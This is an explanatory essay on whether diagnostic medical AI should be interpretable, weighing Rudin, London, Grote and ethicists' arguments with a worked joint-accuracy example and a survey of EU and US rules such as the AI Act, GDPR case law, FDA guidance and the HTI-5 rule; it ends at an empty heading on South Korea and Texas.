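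Cynthia Rudin's team worked on New York's power grid with records that included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable accounts from the 1890s. Because the team could interpret its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. Hospital records also contain many mistakes, so developers of diagnostic software might see a similar benefit, although a comparison of models on a fixed, finished dataset would not detect it.

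Rudin still held this view in 2025. She wrote that points-based scores can match black boxes in many applications if a computer optimises them properly, and that small additive models and decision trees are enough for most noisy problems. Much of the work she cites for this is her own or her collaborators'. She has warned that journals favour papers reporting large gains, which tempts researchers to tune their own method carefully and its rivals poorly. Researchers who hope to show that a simple model matches a black box face the same temptation.

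Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), however, say in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that attempts to make models interpretable have often reduced their accuracy. They cite, among others, the study known for a model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. They mention only "in passing" that Rudin denies any trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because their own defence of interpretable models doesn't depend on her claim.

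*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses one test case for images in detail. Grote calls small decision trees and regression models strongly interpretable, and thinks they are unlikely to replace deep networks where those perform extremely well. Moderately interpretable models combine a deep network with parts that a person can follow. His example is a mammography model by Barnett and colleagues (2021), a team that included Rudin. It estimates whether a breast mass is malignant, partly by comparing the edge of the mass with typical edges learned from earlier images. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of the training images, and the training penalised the network for using other areas.

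The radiologists in the study reached an AUROC of 0.91, and the model reached roughly 0.84. Grote describes this as close, but given one malignant and one benign mass, the model would wrongly rate the benign one as more suspicious about 16 times in 100, compared with about nine for the radiologists. He also considers it unclear how the model compares with a deep network free of its constraints. Rudin's premise is about that comparison, so on Grote's reading the study leaves it untested for mammograms.

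Evidence from ordinary photographs is more encouraging. Rudin describes networks that recognise a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with learned examples. She reports that they were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues had derived them from. Grote discusses BagNets, which work much like the chest X-ray model that averages the scores of 64 squares. BagNets came close to the best deep networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Even a small drop in accuracy could matter in medicine, where one extra missed cancer in a hundred is serious, and photographs of birds are a poor guide to how large the drop would be.

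A lead on a benchmark can also be misleading. Grote cites a review by Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina, which found that the results of the top tenth of medical imaging models were especially noisy when tested on a different benchmark. A black box that leads by a point may lose that advantage in a real hospital. Grote expects interpretable models to be more stable across hospitals, but he doesn't present this as a measured result.

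The widest gap in Rudin's rule concerns large general models. A points score needs a fixed list of inputs and one outcome to predict, whereas a chatbot accepts any question about any disease. A hospital could compare the two on a single task, such as predicting pneumonia from ten recorded facts, and the points score might well perform better. For the chatbot's other uses, there may be no interpretable model to compare it with, and Rudin's rule would then allow the chatbot.

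### London's case for putting accuracy first

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not require its software to be interpretable, because doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Hatherley and colleagues report two of his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors accept these drugs because they have seen them work, and London would judge diagnostic software the same way.

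He also thinks that explanations can do harm in a field where so much is unknown. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, for instance, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong. A doctor who can interpret a model might make a similar mistake by treating an association in the data as a cause and acting on it.

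London is concerned about the patients whose disease a less accurate model would miss. An interpretable model with a sensitivity of 88% would miss 200 more cases in every 10,000 people with the disease than a black box with a sensitivity of 90%. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence of a benefit that offsets such losses. He wants developers to test each system on the specific task it will perform, compare it with standard care, preferably in randomised trials, and limit it to the uses for which it has passed.

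London and Rudin disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to accepting a less accurate model, but Rudin's rule allows a hospital to use a black box when it is more accurate. If the two models are equally accurate, he has little reason to oppose the interpretable one. They do disagree about how often black boxes are more accurate, and about whether developers should have to look for an interpretable alternative first. They also disagree about how far to trust a measured advantage in accuracy, since Rudin suspects that black boxes contain errors that testing has missed.

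Grote identifies a weakness in the comparison with drugs. If a trial includes the relevant kinds of patients, doctors can often expect a drug to work similarly elsewhere, but a model's performance can change even at another hospital in the same city. A trial is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere than of how a drug will, and a hospital has more reason to examine how the model works or to test it again locally. Hatherley and colleagues grant that the comparison is a powerful argument against banning black boxes altogether, but say it doesn't settle whether interpretable models have advantages that make them preferable.

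### The accuracy of doctor and model together

In their main reply to London, Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate diagnostic model doesn't guarantee healthier patients. Lithium acts on the patient directly, but a model used as a second reader helps only through what the doctor does with its output, and doctors may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. This aversion is more common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. If doctors refuse to use a black box, patients don't benefit from its accuracy, even if the refusal is unreasonable.

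Hatherley and colleagues add that some doctors don't need the most accurate model. In one interview study, a pathologist said that software that only pointed out suspicious areas did not have to be very accurate, because the pathologist would look at them anyway. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy could be a lethal prejudice too.

A simple formula shows when they would be right. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let o be the share of its right outputs that the doctor wrongly overrides, and c the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects. Then

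joint accuracy = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

The first term counts the right outputs that survive the doctor's review, and the second counts the wrong ones that she catches. The following numbers are invented. A black box is right in 92% of cases, and the doctor corrects 15% of its errors. An interpretable model is right in only 90%, but because the doctor can follow its steps, she corrects 45% of its errors. In both cases she wrongly overrides 2% of the right outputs. Out of 1,000 patients:

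| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 920 | 900 |
| Doctor wrongly overrides it | 18.4 | 18 |
| Model is wrong | 80 | 100 |
| Doctor corrects it | 12 | 45 |
| Final diagnosis is right | 913.6 | 927 |

The doctor is more accurate with the less accurate model, at 92.7% against 91.4% with the black box. She does slightly worse with the black box than it does alone, because she changes about 18 right answers to wrong ones and corrects only 12 wrong ones.

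The conclusion depends on c, the share of the model's errors that the doctor corrects. If she corrected only 15% of the interpretable model's errors, the same as for the black box, joint accuracy would be 89.7%, lower than with the black box. The two designs are equally accurate when she corrects about 32% of the interpretable model's errors, so in this example an interpretable design must roughly double her correction rate to match the black box. The required rate rises as the accuracy gap between the models widens. If the interpretable model were right in only 85% of cases, she would have to correct about 54% of its errors.

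Joint accuracy also depends on o, the share of right outputs the doctor overrides. A doctor who can see every step may reject a right answer because one step looks odd. If she overrode 4% of the interpretable model's right outputs instead of 2%, joint accuracy would fall to 90.9%, below the black box's. But if algorithm aversion led her to override 5% of the black box's right outputs, its joint accuracy would fall to 88.6%.

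Hatherley and colleagues give reasons to expect o to be higher for black boxes, but they don't show that c is higher for interpretable models. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot faults even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in. Only experiments can measure o and c, and both may vary with the disease and the doctor's experience.

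The formula also shows where London's position is strongest. When software works without a doctor, as in some screening for diabetic eye disease, nobody overrides or corrects it. Both o and c are then zero, and joint accuracy is simply p. An interpretable model could still help the developer find mistakes before release, but it could not make up for lower accuracy while in use. (The formula treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, so a real comparison would have to count them separately.)

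### Grote's doubts about interpretable models

Grote concludes that interpretable design is the most promising available approach, but he has several doubts about it. The mammography model compares masses with known examples, which suits a task where radiologists largely agree on what to look for. For a disease with poorly understood signs, developers may not know what examples or findings to build in. Training such a model to recognise many diseases could also require a lot of computing power. Grote also wants evidence that interpretable design helps developers control the models and helps doctors make fewer mistakes, especially compared with ordinary post hoc explanations.

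Grote also questions the line between an interpretable model and a black box with an explanation added. Developers can build a component into the last layers of a network to highlight parts of an image, or attach one afterwards, and he asks whether building it in makes the highlighting any more faithful or robust. Rudin's answer for the networks that recognise birds is that their similarity scores are part of the calculation, since the final answer is a weighted sum of them. But the network has also learned what counts as similar. A radiologist could see that the model matched the edge of a mass to an earlier cancer and still not know why it scored the two as similar.

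Grote accepts that new black boxes may outperform every interpretable model on some tasks. Hospitals would then have to choose between software that performs superbly in some conditions but can fail badly in others, and software that is less impressive but better understood and more stable. He prefers the second because wrong diagnoses can lead to wrong treatment. London could reply that the less accurate software also produces wrong diagnoses, and that its stability needs to be tested.

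## Ethical arguments for requiring explanations, and the replies

Rudin and London both judge diagnostic software mainly by its results. Some ethicists argue that hospitals owe patients and doctors an explanation even when a black box gives the best results. They make four main arguments, each of which would entitle a patient to different information.

An invented case helps to compare them. Ruth is 52 and has had a routine mammogram. The hospital's software puts her in its "high suspicion" band. In tests, 30 of every 100 women in that band had cancer. The radiologist sees a small dense area that could be normal tissue. Ruth can have a needle biopsy now or another mammogram in six months.

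### Informed consent and shared decisions

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, imagine a future in which black boxes diagnose more accurately than any doctor. Doctors would then have a duty to follow the software, much as a family doctor defers to a specialist. Bjerring and Busch think this duty would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

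1. A patient can make an informed decision only if her doctor can explain the reasons for his advice.
2. A doctor who follows a black box cannot explain why it produced its result.
3. Therefore, a patient whose doctor follows a black box cannot make an informed decision.

In an example from Bjerring and Busch, a network that draws on hundreds of variables estimates that a patient called Mary has a 92% risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer. Mary asks why her risk is so high. Her doctor can only say that the network is very accurate and has compared her with many similar people, and Bjerring and Busch doubt that this would leave her even minimally informed. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above the treatment Mary prefers, and nobody can tell her why.

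The dispute is over the first step. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors need to explain what the treatment options would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. On that view, Ruth needs to know that her chance of cancer is about 30%, what a biopsy involves, how often biopsies miss a cancer and how a six-month delay might harm her. She can weigh these without knowing which part of the image raised her score.

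An explanation would matter to Ruth if it changed the 30%. Suppose the software had flagged a scar from earlier surgery as a tumour. If her doctor knew this, he could tell her that her own chance was much lower. Even without an explanation, a biopsy would probably settle the question. Mary has no such test, because the network has predicted a cancer that she may not yet have. The consent argument is therefore stronger for long-range predictions than for diagnoses that doctors can confirm.

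Bjerring and Busch anticipate London's point that doctors already prescribe drugs nobody can explain. They reply that a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how those people fared. They say a network, by contrast, might depend on an unintelligible mixture of coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. But this compares the trials of a drug with the inner workings of a network. If researchers have tested the network properly, a doctor can tell the patient who the test patients were and how often the predictions came true, which is the same kind of information the doctor would give about a drug.

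McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that AI that recommends treatments could undermine shared decisions if it contains fixed and covert value judgements, returning medicine to the days when doctors decided what was best for patients. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She wants "value-flexible" software that responds to each patient's goals. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that even a diagnosis can contain a hidden view of what counts as a healthy or normal body.

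*Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, a reply to McDougall, objects that she fails to distinguish giving advice from making the decision. Durán and Jongsma similarly blame any loss of autonomy on a lack of choice, not on opacity. They suggest that software rank several suitable treatments instead of naming one, and that the doctor or the software add the risks and side effects.

These replies assume that the doctor and patient can see where the value judgement is made. In Ruth's case, much of it is made in choosing the cut-off for "high suspicion". A company that worries most about missed cancers will set the cut-off low, which means more healthy women will be sent for biopsies. Ruth may care more about avoiding an unnecessary biopsy, so she should know where the cut-off is and why. She could learn this from a disclosure document but not from a heat map.

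### Contesting a result, and the double standard

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued in several works that patients must be able to challenge what the software concludes. Ploug and Holm, in *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, say that this right should determine how transparent medical AI has to be. In outline:

1. Patients have a moral right to contest medical decisions that rely on AI.
2. A patient can contest a decision effectively only if she knows enough about how it came about.
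3. Therefore, her doctors must be able to give her that information.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, call this a patient-centric approach to explainable AI. To contest her result, Ruth would want to know whether the software used the right images and medical history, and how often it is wrong for women with breasts as dense as hers. She would also want to know whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the score. She probably can't read a mammogram, so a heat map would not help her much. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

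A right to contest would matter more to a woman with a low score whom the clinic sends home even though she can feel a lump. Ruth can resolve her doubts by accepting the biopsy, but this woman needs grounds to demand one.

Critics reply that patients seldom get the real reasons from human doctors either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made the best-known case for this reply in 2019. Hill reconstructs it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken. Critics support the first premise by noting that people often explain a decision afterwards with reasons that don't match how they made it. For example, Ruth's radiologist might say that the edge of the dense area looks irregular when she was reacting to something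 else.

Hill rejects the second premise. He argues that human judgement, though opaque, is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, whereas AI systems differ more from one another, change faster and can go wrong in ways that no person would. Hill's own examples are new, well-hidden forms of discrimination and the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A less extreme example, from medicine, is an AI system that relies on a shortcut. A radiologist's hunch about Ruth may be wrong, but it is unlikely to depend on the style of the letter that marks the left side of the image. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

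Hill's contrast is less convincing for a narrow diagnostic tool. A network that no longer learns will usually give the same mammogram the same score every time, while two radiologists may disagree about it. If the concern is that software fails in unfamiliar ways, testing it in many hospitals might address that just as well as explanations would.

The double-standard reply also leaves out that a person's stated reason can justify a decision even if it did not cause it. A second radiologist can check whether the edge of the dense area is irregular. If it is, Ruth has a reason to choose the biopsy, whatever led the first radiologist to her opinion.

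### Responsibility for advice that a doctor cannot check

Durán and Jongsma set out a third argument in order to answer it:

1. A doctor can be morally responsible for a diagnosis only if she can explain how it came about.
2. She cannot explain a diagnosis that comes from a black box.
3. Therefore, if she relies on a black box and it is wrong, she is not responsible for the mistake.

When doctors rely on a black-box AI for a diagnosis, a patient could be harmed and no doctor would have to answer for it. Ethicists call this a responsibility gap. Hospitals could close it by giving doctors explanations of the AI's output or by avoiding black boxes.

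Durán and Jongsma reject the first premise. Doctors answer for mistakes they make with MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how a scanner works. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it. They say a doctor should at least understand the data that go into the software and their quality, and be able to judge whether the output is reasonable, but need not be a programmer.

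The comparison with scanners is imperfect, because a scanner produces an image for the doctor to interpret and a diagnostic network produces the interpretation. Still, Ruth's radiologist can meet the minimum standard, because she can see whether the mammogram is blurred and whether the dense area could plausibly be a cancer. Mary's doctor can't check a 92% risk this way, because it depends on hundreds of variables. On this argument, Ruth should know who is recommending the biopsy and whether the radiologist agrees with the software.

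Durán and Jongsma also explain why a doctor might be justified in believing a result that she can't trace. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, she may believe it if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks of the system against known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact
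- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations alone could give a doctor reason to trust an AI system. The method that draws a heat map is also an algorithm she can't follow, so she needs a reason to trust that method too. Using another algorithm to explain it would raise the same problem. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't affect interpretable models, which need no second algorithm to explain them. Their main question about interpretable models is whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI.

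They argue that a system's reliability justifies believing its output but is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose software detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first. Ruth can likewise accept the 30% figure and still choose to wait.

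Véliz and colleagues point out a tension in the theory, since Durán and Jongsma say both that reliabilism does not require transparency and that transparency is necessary for reliability. Durán and Jongsma respond that reliabilism is a "genuine alternative to transparency". Véliz and colleagues also warn that a reliable system can become unreliable. In their example, a network learns to give cancer patients who live near a toxic factory a graver diagnosis in doubtful cases. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the network may keep giving the graver diagnosis, and some patients will have unnecessary surgery. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment.

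### Finding errors and unfair treatment

A doctor who saw a patient's postcode listed among the reasons for a score might have asked about the factory sooner. This suggests a fourth argument:

1. Hospitals have a duty to find errors and unfair treatment in the software they use.
2. Overall accuracy figures can hide faults that an explanation would expose.
3. Therefore, hospitals should use software that comes with explanations.

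Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on health, accepted part of this argument in a September 2020 talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she said explanations can help people audit and monitor a model for flaws and bias. But knowing how a model works does not automatically expose bias, because the auditor must also know what biases the clinical data contain.

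The argument therefore supports giving explanations to auditors more than to Ruth. Unfairness is usually a pattern across many patients. If the software wrongly flagged healthy Black women more often than healthy white women, the heat map for any one of them could look normal. An auditor would find the pattern by comparing error rates between the groups and might then use explanations to look for its cause. Ruth would benefit more from knowing the audit's results for women like her.

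### False understanding and blurred accountability

By 2021, lawmakers had begun moving towards requiring explanations for algorithmic decisions. Babic, Gerke and colleagues opposed such a requirement for health care in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, July 2021). Like Rudin, they start from the fact that a post hoc explanation only approximates the black box. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because users wrongly believe they understand the model better.

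They add that an explanation can be unstable. Changing a few pixels of Ruth's mammogram might completely change the explanation but not her score, and even an expert might not know why. A doctor who noticed this would have good reason to doubt the software.

Babic and colleagues also reply to the responsibility argument. Suppose Ruth has cancer, the software misses it, and an investigator wants to know why. An explanation that matches the model imperfectly could lead him to the wrong cause. Many products also contain several black boxes, so he would have to piece together several partial explanations. With an interpretable model, he could usually retrace the steps.

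Critics argue that requiring explanations also has drawbacks. People tend to turn scattered facts into a story, and a simple explanation can make them overconfident. Developers might also have to give up complex models that are hard to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in image reading and genetics.

Babic and colleagues would rather regulators assess how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, using well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined it. The comparison fits the regulation they propose better than the regulation in place in 2021. They note that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing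 product, usually without a clinical trial.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. Ruth's doctor, for example, might run the software again with an additional image. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, though they don't call it one. The doctor would learn something true about the software, because the new score comes from the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

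They make an exception for decisions about scarce resources. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide which patients could use a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance. Ruth's case is different as long as the hospital can offer a biopsy to every woman who needs one. If it had only ten appointments a week and used the scores to allocate them, the same reasoning would apply to her.

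### What validation can tell one patient

Supporters hope that explanations will build trust among health workers, make the software's decisions transparent and reduce bias. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve any of these goals for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to the same goals, and they caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

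Ruth's heat map would probably colour the dense area whether it was cancer or normal tissue, so her doctor can't use it to check whether this particular score is right. It may even make him less careful. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see how a model weighed its inputs. That result also counts against Rudin's interpretable models, which show their weights in the same way. Ghassemi said that doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like the one in front of them.

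Validation has a similar limit. From it, Ruth's doctor learns that about 30 in 100 women in the high-suspicion band have cancer, but not which 30. Testers can narrow the group to women more like her, but the estimate then becomes less certain. If the 30% came from 200 women in the band, its margin of error would be about six points either way. If only 20 of them were close to Ruth in age and breast density, and six of those had cancer, the margin would be about 20 points. Validation is still the better guide, because the doctor knows roughly how uncertain its estimate is, and he seldom knows that about a heat map.

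### Answers since 2021

Some later work strengthens the critics' case. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that explanations must meet certain conditions before anyone can have a moral duty to provide them, and further conditions before the law should require them. They say current methods fail these conditions, partly because the explanations can't guide people's actions and plans. Gerdes (2025), in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, accepts that autonomy requires some kind of explainability but relies on rigorous validation to supply part of it.

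Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations and revisit doubts about whether the methods are reliable and whether they belong in guidelines and standards. Any such standard would also have to cover very different kinds of explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, note that an explanation might highlight passages of text or list measurements in a table, depending on the data and the setting.

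Defenders could answer Babic and colleagues by giving up the claim that an explanation shows how the model reached its result. Suppose the software draws a box on Ruth's mammogram, and inside it the radiologist finds a cluster of tiny calcium deposits that she had overlooked. She now has evidence for a biopsy that she can check herself, even if the network responded to something else. The box has helped in the same way as the first radiologist's remark about the irregular edge. But this defence works only when the user can judge the evidence, so it doesn't help Mary's doctor, or a family doctor looking at a retinal photograph. And if the radiologist finds nothing inside the box, she doesn't know whether the software is wrong or has detected something that she can't see.

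Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss such disagreements in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* and ask how doctors should work with AI to get the best outcomes for patients. All four ethical arguments give Ruth some claim to be told that her radiologist and the software disagree. She could then ask how often each has been right in similar cases, if the hospital has tracked this.

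## What laws and regulators require

Neither the European Union (EU) nor the United States bans black-box models from diagnosis. Their rules mostly require makers to give hospitals information about a system as a whole, and patients have a legal right to an explanation in only a few situations. In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules on medical AI, and the US government decided to withdraw its most detailed disclosure rule.

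### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Software can be high-risk because it falls under a product safety law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the emergency triage of patients. Software that reads chest X-rays or mammograms is normally high-risk under Annex I.

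Under Article 13, the maker of a high-risk system must give the hospital instructions that cover its purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Besides these disclosures, the article requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret" its output. This could mean that the doctor needs to know only what a score of 87% means and how often such scores are right, or that she also needs to know why this patient received it. The first reading fits the text better, because makers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A maker whose software offers no explanations could argue that it has nothing to describe.

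Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't oblige makers to supply any.

Article 86 gives a patient the right to ask a hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the hospital based the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. However, the article covers only the uses in Annex III, and not software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Ruth therefore could not use it to ask about her mammogram. A man whom triage software sent to the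 back of an emergency department's queue could use it, although the hospital might comply without saying how the model calculated his score. The distinction makes little medical sense, since a missed cancer can harm a patient as much as a long wait.

None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, including medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the original deadline for devices as 2 August 2027, a year earlier. Article 111 exempts most systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their makers significantly change the design.

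The date when Article 86 takes effect is less certain. The article is in a separate chapter on remedies, so a patient might argue that the delay to makers' duties doesn't affect it. But it depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, so a court could decide that the right starts only when the other high-risk rules do.

Medical devices remain in the high-risk group for now. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, which discusses the provisional deal of May 2026, also describes a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. If the EU adopts that proposal, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to most diagnostic software. The Omnibus itself widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This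 could help auditors, who need to know patients' ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

### Data-protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, may also help patients get an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask whoever controls her data for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. This right mainly concerns decisions under Article 22, which software makes without real human involvement and which have legal or similarly significant effects.

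The EU's Court of Justice explained what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

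The words "actually applied" appear to require that an explanation be faithful, which the AMA's definition of an explainable device does not. A hospital that gave a patient a plausible but unfaithful account of an automated decision would not meet the court's standard. A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

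In most hospitals, though, a doctor makes the final decision, so Article 22 may not apply. In an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the court held that a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that the same is true when a doctor nearly always follows the software, but doctors usually have other evidence about the patient, so the outcome is hard to predict. The right applies most clearly where software works without a clinician, as in some screening for diabetic eye disease. Even there, the kind of explanation the court suggested is less useful for a photograph than for a credit file. A customer can understand that a smaller debt would have changed her score, but a patient would learn little from being told which pixels would have to differ to change her result.

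### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

In the United States, makers have a strong reason to care whether their software counts as a medical device, because devices come under the FDA's authority. Congress exempted some software for clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

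- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first criterion, no program that reads X-rays or mammograms qualifies for the exemption, however well it explains its results. The exemption covers tools that work from facts in the patient's record, and for these tools the fourth criterion is the closest the law comes to requiring an explanation.

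The FDA interprets that criterion mainly as a disclosure requirement. It recommends that makers state in plain language whom the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they developed it, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs, and says clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses the age and daily step count of a person with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. The doctor sees the patient's average step count over time beside the figures for similar people, with a note of any days that have no data.

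A maker can follow the FDA's recommendations without building an interpretable model. The FDA lists AI among the acceptable general approaches and applies the same advice to complex and proprietary software. It is less clear whether a deep network can meet the wording of the statute, which refers to the basis for the software's recommendations. A clinician who sees the network's inputs and test results, but not how it combined the inputs, has reviewed only the evidence for the tool as a whole. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA allows makers to satisfy the statute in other ways.

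The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

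The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure, citing a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That paper is weak support for a rule about hospitals in 2026, but the argument that clinicians lack time to review the advice is plausible without it.

Under this exemption, a clinician's ability to check the advice replaces FDA review. London would probably object, because a maker can qualify without the FDA confirming that the software is accurate. The arrangement protects patients only if clinicians check the advice and are good at spotting mistakes.

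For software that still counts as a medical device, the FDA's 2024 transparency principles are not legally binding, and a maker can follow them even if its model is a black box. They encourage makers to consider patients as well as clinicians, and to provide information when users need it, for example by showing an on-screen warning when it becomes relevant.

### The disclosure rule that Washington is withdrawing

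Another US rule, HTI-1, covered predictive tools in electronic health records whether or not they were medical devices. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it in December 2023 and described it as the first of its kind. The rule applied to developers of certified health-record software. HHS (2023) reported that this software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

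From January 2025, these developers had to make available 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built the tool, who paid for it, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks. The rule did not entitle anyone to an explanation of an individual patient's score.

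On 28 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs certification for the department, published the HTI-5 final rule. It removes the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). After that, hospitals that want the information in the source attributes will largely have to negotiate for it in their contracts.

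ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers had an interest in reporting this, since the rule cost them money. The rule also let them put the information behind a link, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows, and a busy nurse may never open it. The information may still have been useful to the people who choose a hospital's software. The American Hospital Association, which represents many of those buyers, asked ONC to keep the requirements, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. Although few shoppers read every label, a label can help those who do and discourage manufacturers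 from using ingredients they would rather not list.

### South Korea and Texas

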